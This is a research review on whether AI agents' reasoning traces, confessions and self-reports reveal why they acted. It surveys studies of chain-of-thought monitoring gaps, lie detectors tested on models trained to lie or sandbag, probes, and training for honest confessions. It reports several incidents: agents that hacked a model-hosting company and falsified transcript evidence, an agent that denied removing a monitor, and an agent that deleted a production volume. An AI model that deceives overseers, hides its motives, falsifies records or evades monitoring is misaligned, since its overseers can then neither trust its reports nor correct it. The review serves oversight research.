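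One defence of traces is that these tasks were so easy that the model could have answered without any reasoning, so the trace only had to justify the answer. On harder tasks, where the model needs the trace to reach the answer, the trace should contain whatever drove the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, using cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of answering correctly without a trace.

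To find out how often a factor influenced the answer, they removed it from the prompt and measured how much less often the model was right. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the factor and p₀ the share without it, then the factor must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For instance, if a model is right 50 per cent of the time with the factor and 38 per cent without it, R is 24 per cent. This is a minimum, because the factor may also have influenced answers the model could have reached in another way.

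On a difficult medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24 per cent. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. The method shows that the traces are incomplete as a group, but it can't identify which answers these factors influenced, so it can't show that any particular trace is incomplete.

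Bürger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what a model needs a trace to do from what it can do without one. A model might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but then account for the patient's age in a single unwritten step. Similarly, an agent might need a long trace to work out which command deletes a volume, but treat the deletion as safe, without comment, because a file contains the word "staging". The researchers expect a factor to appear in the trace if the model needs many consecutive steps to process it, and they point to earlier experiments, probably of this kind, where monitoring was perfect or nearly so. If they are right, a trace is more likely to reveal an elaborate plan to hide a deletion than a passing doubt about one command.

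If a trace doesn't mention a simple factor, an investigator should treat that as only weak evidence that the model didn't represent it. Suppose a model mentions a risk in 5 per cent of the traces where it represented the risk, and never otherwise. If the investigator starts with a 30 per cent chance that the model represented the risk, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers that chance to only about 29 per cent.

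A trace can also look sound without showing how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on school maths problems with traces that a program can check. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared their steps with how the quantities in the problem depended on one another. Other models, trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems, never wrote a valid trace but still correctly answered 82 per cent of problems of familiar types. The paper does not claim that these models did no useful reasoning internally, and it did not test whether any trace was a faithful record of the model's reasoning.

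*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counted the steps in a trace that affected the answer. Adding a cue that suggested an answer sharply reduced this number, even for questions where the model would have given that answer anyway. A file or tool result that makes a deletion look like the obvious next step might have the same effect, leaving a trace full of considerations that made little difference.

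### Inferring a motive from the record

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the incident, relying mainly on traces and messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they conclude that the agents seemed mainly motivated by finding out how the automated scorer of a cybersecurity test worked, not by stealing the answers.

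The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The agents didn't write this text in response to an investigator's questions. They also had to put their plans into words to coordinate, so the record is less likely to omit the main plan than a reasoning trace is to omit a passing influence.

Even so, the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, and they looked for ways to falsify the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had succeeded in falsifying some parts. One technique made it look as if the agent had run a different command. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale, but it shows why an investigator should compare a transcript with records that the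 agent couldn't edit.

Three people had far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said it was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was examining. An AI reader that accepts the reasons in a trace without checking them makes the same mistake as a person who takes a confession at face value.

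METR had already called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With that access, investigators could rerun the agents under different conditions and check whether the reasons in the record had caused the behaviour.

### Showing what a model believed

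A confession such as "I lied about the backup" implies that the model represented the truth while it stated the opposite. Whether the GPT-6 Astra agent lied when it denied removing a monitor also depends on whether it represented the truth at the time. *Did you lie?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in June 2026, shows that this is hard to determine even for models that researchers have trained to lie.

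The study counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false when making it. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe this, or it might have learned to produce the words as a reflex, without representing them as false. In either case, a lie detector would be correct not to flag the statement, but a researcher who had labelled it a lie would count this as an error by the detector.

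The Institute's researchers surveyed seven families of public models that others had trained to deceive or conceal something, and found little evidence that most of them held the contrary belief. The developers of one family had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). In another family, a model trained to act on a secret belief that the user was female still assumed the user was male in 23 per cent of test cases.

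Asking a model about its objectives doesn't reliably reveal them. Researchers asked 22 yes-or-no questions of a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model said it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". It also denied that anyone had trained it to exploit such flaws, and falsely confessed to a secret objective of taking over the world.

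The researchers therefore trained their own models. They designed seven hidden behaviours, such as giving wrong answers to maths questions asked in English, and trained each one separately into two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One pairing of behaviour and model didn't lie consistently enough, which left 13 trained models. For each behaviour, they wrote instructions describing it, collected the model's responses under those instructions, and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections. They then trained the model on the results with the instructions removed. They discarded responses whose reasoning traces showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

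One of these models was supposed to believe that the user was female. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasoned that it should use feminine forms, and did so. When a user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it wrote in its trace that it knew the user's gender and should deny knowing. It then replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

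Since the training examples included traces, the models might only have learned to write traces of this kind. To check, the researchers gave some of them new tasks where the belief would matter but no question mentioned it. The gender models built on the older Qwen model showed the intended belief in 60 per cent of cases on average, and those built on the newer one did so in 78 per cent. The models that underperformed at maths reasoned about doing so on 94 per cent of new problems. Even a model that held the belief wouldn't score 100 per cent, because it could answer many of these questions well without using it.

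An investigator can adapt this test to a deletion. They could copy the session up to the point just before the command, disconnect the tools, and ask the agent to draft a maintenance notice for everyone who might lose service. If the agent addresses the notice to production customers, it had enough information to work out that production was at risk. But it may have worked this out only because of the new task. A belief that a model can use in one context may not affect what it does in another, and the study's definition requires the belief to be present when the model lies.

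Labels based on consistent behaviour can also be wrong. In one existing test, researchers assume a model is lying if it answers a question correctly in harmless settings but incorrectly when the question seems dangerous. The Institute used another model to review the labelled answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The second model's labels differed from the originals for 34 per cent of the answers labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled honest. The question set was part of the problem, since roughly a third of its questions may have faulty answer keys.

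### How lie detectors performed

The researchers tested four lie detectors, first on 31 models they had prompted to lie about general knowledge, then on the 13 trained models. Three of the detectors don't read the reasoning trace. One of these is a probe on the model's activations while it makes a statement. Another uses the method of Pacchiardi and colleagues, which looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after 50 unrelated questions.

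The third, Did-You-Lie, is a probe on the model's answer to a follow-up question. To train it, the researchers told models to answer a question about a city honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked each model "did you lie in the last message?" and recorded the activations at the token where it answered yes or no. They removed the runs in which an honest model confessed. Honest models and models that lie and then deny it both answer "no", so the probe can only separate them by some other difference in their activations.

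The fourth detector was another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which judged the whole transcript, including the reasoning trace but not the instructions to lie.

The table gives the median balanced accuracy of the first three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest statements that a detector classifies correctly, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Prompted lying | Trained lying |
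|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The figures for prompted lying come from the comparison with the trained models, but the medians over all the prompted models are similar, at 0.81 to 0.84. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models when the lying was prompted, but nobody has shown that this holds for trained lying.

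If a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 had equal rates of false positives and false negatives, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. That result would raise the probability that the model had lied from 30 to 44 per cent. With a balanced accuracy of 0.85, the ratio would be 5.7 and the probability would rise from 30 to 71 per cent. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may be useful alongside other tools.

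To find the reason for the drop, they also instructed an untrained model to keep the user's gender secret. The first two detectors did little better than chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie however it arises. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training had made the lie harder for it to detect.

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, but this overstates how well it would do in general. The researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning traces, which the judge could read, showed the hidden belief. On prompted lying, its lowest scores, 0.52 to 0.60, were for four models that don't write separate reasoning traces.

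Circularity is hard to avoid when testing lie detectors. To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believed the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore contain only lies that at least one method can detect, and it is unknown how well any detector works on other lies.

If a team building a test for confessions labels a run "knew the risk" only when the trace mentions the risk, it will mislabel runs in which the model represented the risk without writing it down. Truthful confessions of knowledge in those runs will then be scored as false, and detectors that read traces will look more accurate than they are. The team could instead plant a warning in a tool result and label the runs by whether they contained it. That avoids relying on the trace, but it establishes only that the model had access to the warning, not that it took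 the warning into account.

### Applying a probe before the question

Comparing a model's self-report with its activations can show that a convincing report is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network partly used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near these, but when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, as schools teach.

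Someone with the model's weights and the exact tokens can make the same comparison for a deletion by recomputing the activations at the command. With a commercial model, usually only its developer can do this. The investigator also needs a probe for the state described in the confession, such as representing a risk to production, and has to decide where in the text to apply it.

Martorell and Bianchi's experiments show why it matters where in a conversation a probe is read. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models and trained probes to measure how happy, interested, focused and impulsive the model was. At every turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. They compared the probe's reading at the start of the rating with its reading at the start of the model's next ordinary reply.

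The rating question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous answer, which didn't mention any inner state, shifted it by the same amount. Without a rating question, readings at the start of consecutive replies correlated at 0.50. The reading after the rating question correlated at only 0.12 with the reading at the next ordinary reply.

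Among the combinations of model and state where ratings and probe readings were clearly positively related, readings from before the question explained an average of only 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, while readings from after it explained 13.6 per cent. Steering a model's activations along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings did depend on the internal state, but they were weak evidence of the model's state before the question.

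These models were small, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the questions were about mood rather than misconduct. All the questions required a numerical answer, and preparing to write a number may account for some of the shift. A request to explain a deletion could have a larger or smaller effect.

An investigator can check a confession by reading the model's activations at the command or just before it. These activations depend only on the text up to that point, so a later accusation can't change them. The check still works after someone has questioned the agent, as long as the investigator has the original text up to the command. A probe applied where the confession begins, by contrast, measures a state that the accusation may have helped to produce.

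This also limits the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question. The probe might help show whether a denial is honest, but it is less suited to finding out what the model knew when it acted. An agent that realizes only after reading the complaint that its earlier statement was false might produce a similar score to one that knew all along.

Probes have other weaknesses. An earlier study reported that a probe on the model's statements caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. *Did you lie?* found that the released code set the threshold differently from the published description, and that correcting this reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2 per cent. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found that false alarms can become too frequent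 for practical use when a detector's training data don't match the cases it has to judge. A probe trained on lies about capital cities may therefore be useless for detecting lies about database deletions.

An investigator who has both a trace and a probe reading should avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the trace mentions the risk, a word such as "production" is already in the context when the model issues the command, and the probe may be responding to that word. A positive reading is more informative when neither the trace nor the tool results mention the risk.

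### What would falsify a claim about causes

Even a reliable probe can't show that the representation it detects caused the act or influenced the later explanation. In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh proposed a standard for testing whether the cause of a decision also influenced the model's explanation of it.

Eftekharizadeh tested four models using 2,116 multiple-choice questions, and put a sentence before each one claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, the sentence made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more likely, so it was a known cause of their choices. But when asked why they had chosen their answers, three of the four models mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

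These omissions don't show whether the model made up its explanation from the answer alone or whether the expert's opinion shaped the explanation without the model mentioning it. Researchers have to intervene in the network to tell which happened, and Eftekharizadeh specifies in advance which result would count against each type of evidence.

| Apparent evidence that the explanation used the cue | Result that would undermine it |
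|---|---|
| A few parts of the network carry most of the cue's effect | Other parts, matched for layer, type and general importance, carry as much |
| Copying activations from the decision into the explanation changes it | Activations from a run with a different cue change it by the same amount |
| Researchers can read the cue from a direction in the activations, and altering that direction changes the explanation | A direction fitted to shuffled cue labels has an equal effect |

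The researcher also has to choose which part of the network to alter before seeing which choice works, and can analyse the final test data only once. Trying many parts and many strengths of alteration until one gives a positive result would make a chance finding likely.

None of the apparent evidence from the three main models passed its control, so the link is unproven but not ruled out. A fourth model passed one test, but the intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, so that result is uncertain. An intervention can also make a word slightly more likely without changing the explanation the model writes, so Eftekharizadeh measures changes in probability and changes in the written text separately.

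A researcher with access to the model's weights could test the PocketOS agent's claim that it deleted the volume to "fix" a credential mismatch. They would create a second run in which the agent issues the same command because the disk is full. They would then copy the activations at the command from the second run into the original run, leave the original text unchanged, and ask for an explanation. If the explanation draws on the earlier motive, "the disk was full" should become a more likely answer, and the increase should be larger than with activations from a run where the command had some other cause. If activations from those other runs increase the likelihood just as much, the test gives no reason to think that the explanation used the motive.

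## Whether training makes confessions more truthful

Training can make a model confess more often for several reasons. The model may become more willing to admit faults it already recognized, or better at finding faults in its own log. It may also gain access to the state it was in when it acted, in which case an engineer could learn something from "I knew it might reach production" that isn't in the log. Greater willingness could provide that information only if the model already had this access and had learned to deny it.

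| What training may improve | How a team could test for it |
|---|---|
| Willingness to admit | Show the untrained model its own act as another system's work. If it already sees the fault, training may only have made it readier to admit it. |
| Skill at judging a log | Give the trained model logs from other models. If it finds more faults there too, it has become a better reader. |
| Access to the earlier state | Change the state at the act, keep every token the same, and see whether the trained model's confession follows the state more closely than the untrained model's. |

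### Willingness without new access

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. They made 770 examples from 385 school-level questions, using one correct and one false answer to each question. In each example, the model gives one of these answers, the user asks whether it is true, and the model replies honestly.

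The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective in the system prompt and an instruction to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to book every flight with American Airlines, although this cost far more. In another, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address. When asked directly, the original model never admitted to a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always did. In runs without a hidden objective, it falsely admitted to having one at most 1 per cent of the time. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task.

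Both the original and the trained model had the objective in their context, so the original already had the information it needed to confess. The admissions also reflected the instruction, whether or not the model had carried it out. Completion rates ranged from 45 to 100 per cent across tasks, so treating an admission as proof of the act would sometimes be a mistake.

The fine-tuned model disclosed most when Li and colleagues began with a multiple-choice question, and it denied or refused more often when they began with open questions. Starting with open questions avoids suggesting an answer, but with this model it would also miss some true admissions.

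### Rewarding honest confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI described training GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer, rewarding the confession only for honesty. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the trained model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. On five tests for made-up facts, the published percentages imply that it admitted to 93 per cent of its fabrications but also confessed after 21 per cent of the answers that contained none. By those figures, a confession was about 4.5 times as likely after an answer with a fabrication as after one without.

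This kind of training can succeed without giving the model access to its earlier state. The reward model scored each confession using the user's request, the answer and the confession itself. A model could therefore earn the reward by rereading the request and answer more carefully. VentureBeat notes that the method works less well when a model believes its false answer, because it then has nothing to confess.

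### Planting a fact for the model to report

To test whether a model is doing more than reading its context well, researchers need a fact about the model that is absent from that context and that they can measure without asking the model. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such facts by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For Macbeth, for example, the models always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.

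For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The character preferred whichever option had the higher score:

U(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Here o₁ to o₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale, and ω₁ to ω₅ are the weights. A weight of −80 on ceiling height means a strong preference for low ceilings. The models were trained on 50 choices per character but were never given the weights.

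The researchers then had each model make 5,000 new choices and calculated which weights best explained them. These learned weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, they asked the models to make similar choices but to output only how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

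This is a strong test because the model can't easily get the right answer any other way. Common sense doesn't help with random weights, since Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Reports from the original models, which hadn't been trained on the choices, correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The reporting conversations contained none of the model's earlier choices, so it couldn't work out its preferences from them. The researchers measured the model's actual weights from its behaviour, not from what it said about itself. By contrast, nobody has independently measured the motive that the PocketOS agent gave for the deletion it carried out.

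Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations between reported and learned weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The reports accounted for 25 to 29 per cent of the variation in the learned weights before this training and about 55 per cent after it. The highest correlation the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

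The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, the models relied on their existing assumptions, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This matters because nobody plants the reasons behind a real agent's mistake. But these preferences partly follow common sense, so an outside model might have guessed them just as well, and the experiment didn't test this.

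Some of the gain may also come from learning how to answer the question. The prompt asked how "heavily" the model had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. An untrained model might rate noise +80 because it matters a lot, when the correct answer is −80 because the character dislikes it. Learning to use the scale would make the reports more accurate without giving the model new access to its preferences.

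Even the result with planted weights concerns a lasting preference, whereas "I knew" refers to a state during one run. Singh and colleagues say the experiment had strong controls, but note that the models may have reported stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring the decision as it happened. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected, because fine-tuning on the choices could have separately taught the models to describe those choices. Their results therefore support a statement like "I give a lot of weight to a volume's name" more than one like "I doubted the name this time".

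### Signs of an accurate report inside the network

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for evidence that a model's reports and choices use the same stored preference. They ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. They left its original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, only on the characters' choices.

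The model learned to report accurately anyway, but later than it learned to choose accurately. In an early saved version, its choices correlated with the planted preferences at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. In a later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report accurately. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports and choices were negatively correlated.

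The researchers removed the adapter from one layer after another to find where the model stored the preferences. In the later version, the effects on choices and reports appeared five or six layers earlier in the 64-layer network. The researchers suggest that the model has to store a preference early enough for the layers that put it into words to use it.

A second experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained adapters on all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model's reports were inaccurate. The reports were much more accurate when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but not when they trained only later layers. Because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of two saved versions. The result also fits the way information moves from earlier to later layers in a transformer.

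In a single run, Qwen3-32B's reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training if the model could reason before reporting. Writing out its reasoning may give the model another way to use preferences stored in later layers.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair made good choices for the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. A score of 1 would mean the patterns were proportional, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36).

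They also switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and tested it on the other. Accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as inaccurate ones to recover the same share of an adapter's effect. This supports the idea that accurate reporters' choices and reports rely on some of the same computation.

Atkinson and colleagues built every accurate adapter on the later version of the model and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the additional training could have increased the similarity for reasons other than accuracy. They also compared 100 characters within the early version, which avoids this problem. The correlation between similarity and accuracy in that comparison was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

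A laboratory couldn't use this measure to certify a single confession, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. Atkinson and colleagues say that a low score isn't strong evidence that a report is inaccurate. They studied adapters rather than fully trained models, and tested only simple preferences over five attributes. The largest Gemma 4 model they tested showed the same early-layer pattern when its reports were accurate, but its accuracy didn't emerge late in training as Qwen's had.

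### When training changes the behaviour it describes

Blandfort and Pawar, who had found that models describe themselves no better than they describe AI agents in general, also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. They then tested how well each model could predict its tendency to agree in new categories of questions, and all four improved. The correlation between predicted and actual tendency rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B, and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

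But the fine-tuning also changed how readily the models agreed, most of all in Llama. A model trained on a record of its old behaviour may therefore describe how it used to behave. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama also partly described its old behaviour, but their table shows that its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74). The change in behaviour is clear, but its effect on the accuracy of self-reports is less certain.

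The improvement didn't transfer broadly to other kinds of self-description. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict features of its answer to a single prompt, as Binder and colleagues had done, and its accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent. But its descriptions of how often it would do something across many situations hardly improved, with the average correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19.

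After Llama was trained on its own record, its self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.22. But a prediction of Llama's behaviour based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.13, because the training had made Llama behave more like them. More than half of the gain in its self-reports may therefore have come from Llama becoming easier for anyone to predict, rather than from better self-knowledge.

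Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training may work better for reports about single prompts, because the model computes its answer while processing the prompt and only has to learn to report something already in its activations. But it may have to memorize how often it does something across many situations. This could explain why Plunkett and colleagues got better results, since their models had to use the planted weights in every choice. If so, training is more likely to improve a confession like "the volume's name influenced me" than one like "I often act before checking".

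Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way to reduce the problem of drift. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change without a particular cue, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question. All the training explanations described the original model's behaviour. To keep the new behaviour close to the original, they minimized

explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

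where λ controls how heavily the training penalizes changes in behaviour.

The behaviour still changed somewhat, but the explanations tended to change with it. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints and 82 per cent for moral judgements about Reddit posts. The figure was only 63 per cent for refusals of requests, which are closer to an agent's work because the model writes a free-form reply. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

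Guo and colleagues also copied activations between prompts and measured the effect on the model's answers and the effect on its explanations. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it, which suggests that the penalty led the model to share more computation between answering and explaining.

This kind of training could help an investigation because it produces claims that someone can check by removing the cue and rerunning the session. But a model could make a correct claim by simulating itself, without any memory of the original act. *Introspection Adapters* trains models to report a wider range of learned behaviours, but it likewise does not test whether they have privileged access to facts about themselves, leaving that to future work.

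Training a copy of an agent after an incident can't give it access to the state of the model that acted. The copy has different weights, so it computes different activations even when it processes the same log. Its explanation may be better than the original agent's, but it is still a closely related model's interpretation of the log. A developer who wants an agent to report its own earlier state has to train it before deployment, then measure again how often the version that users will run makes true and false admissions.
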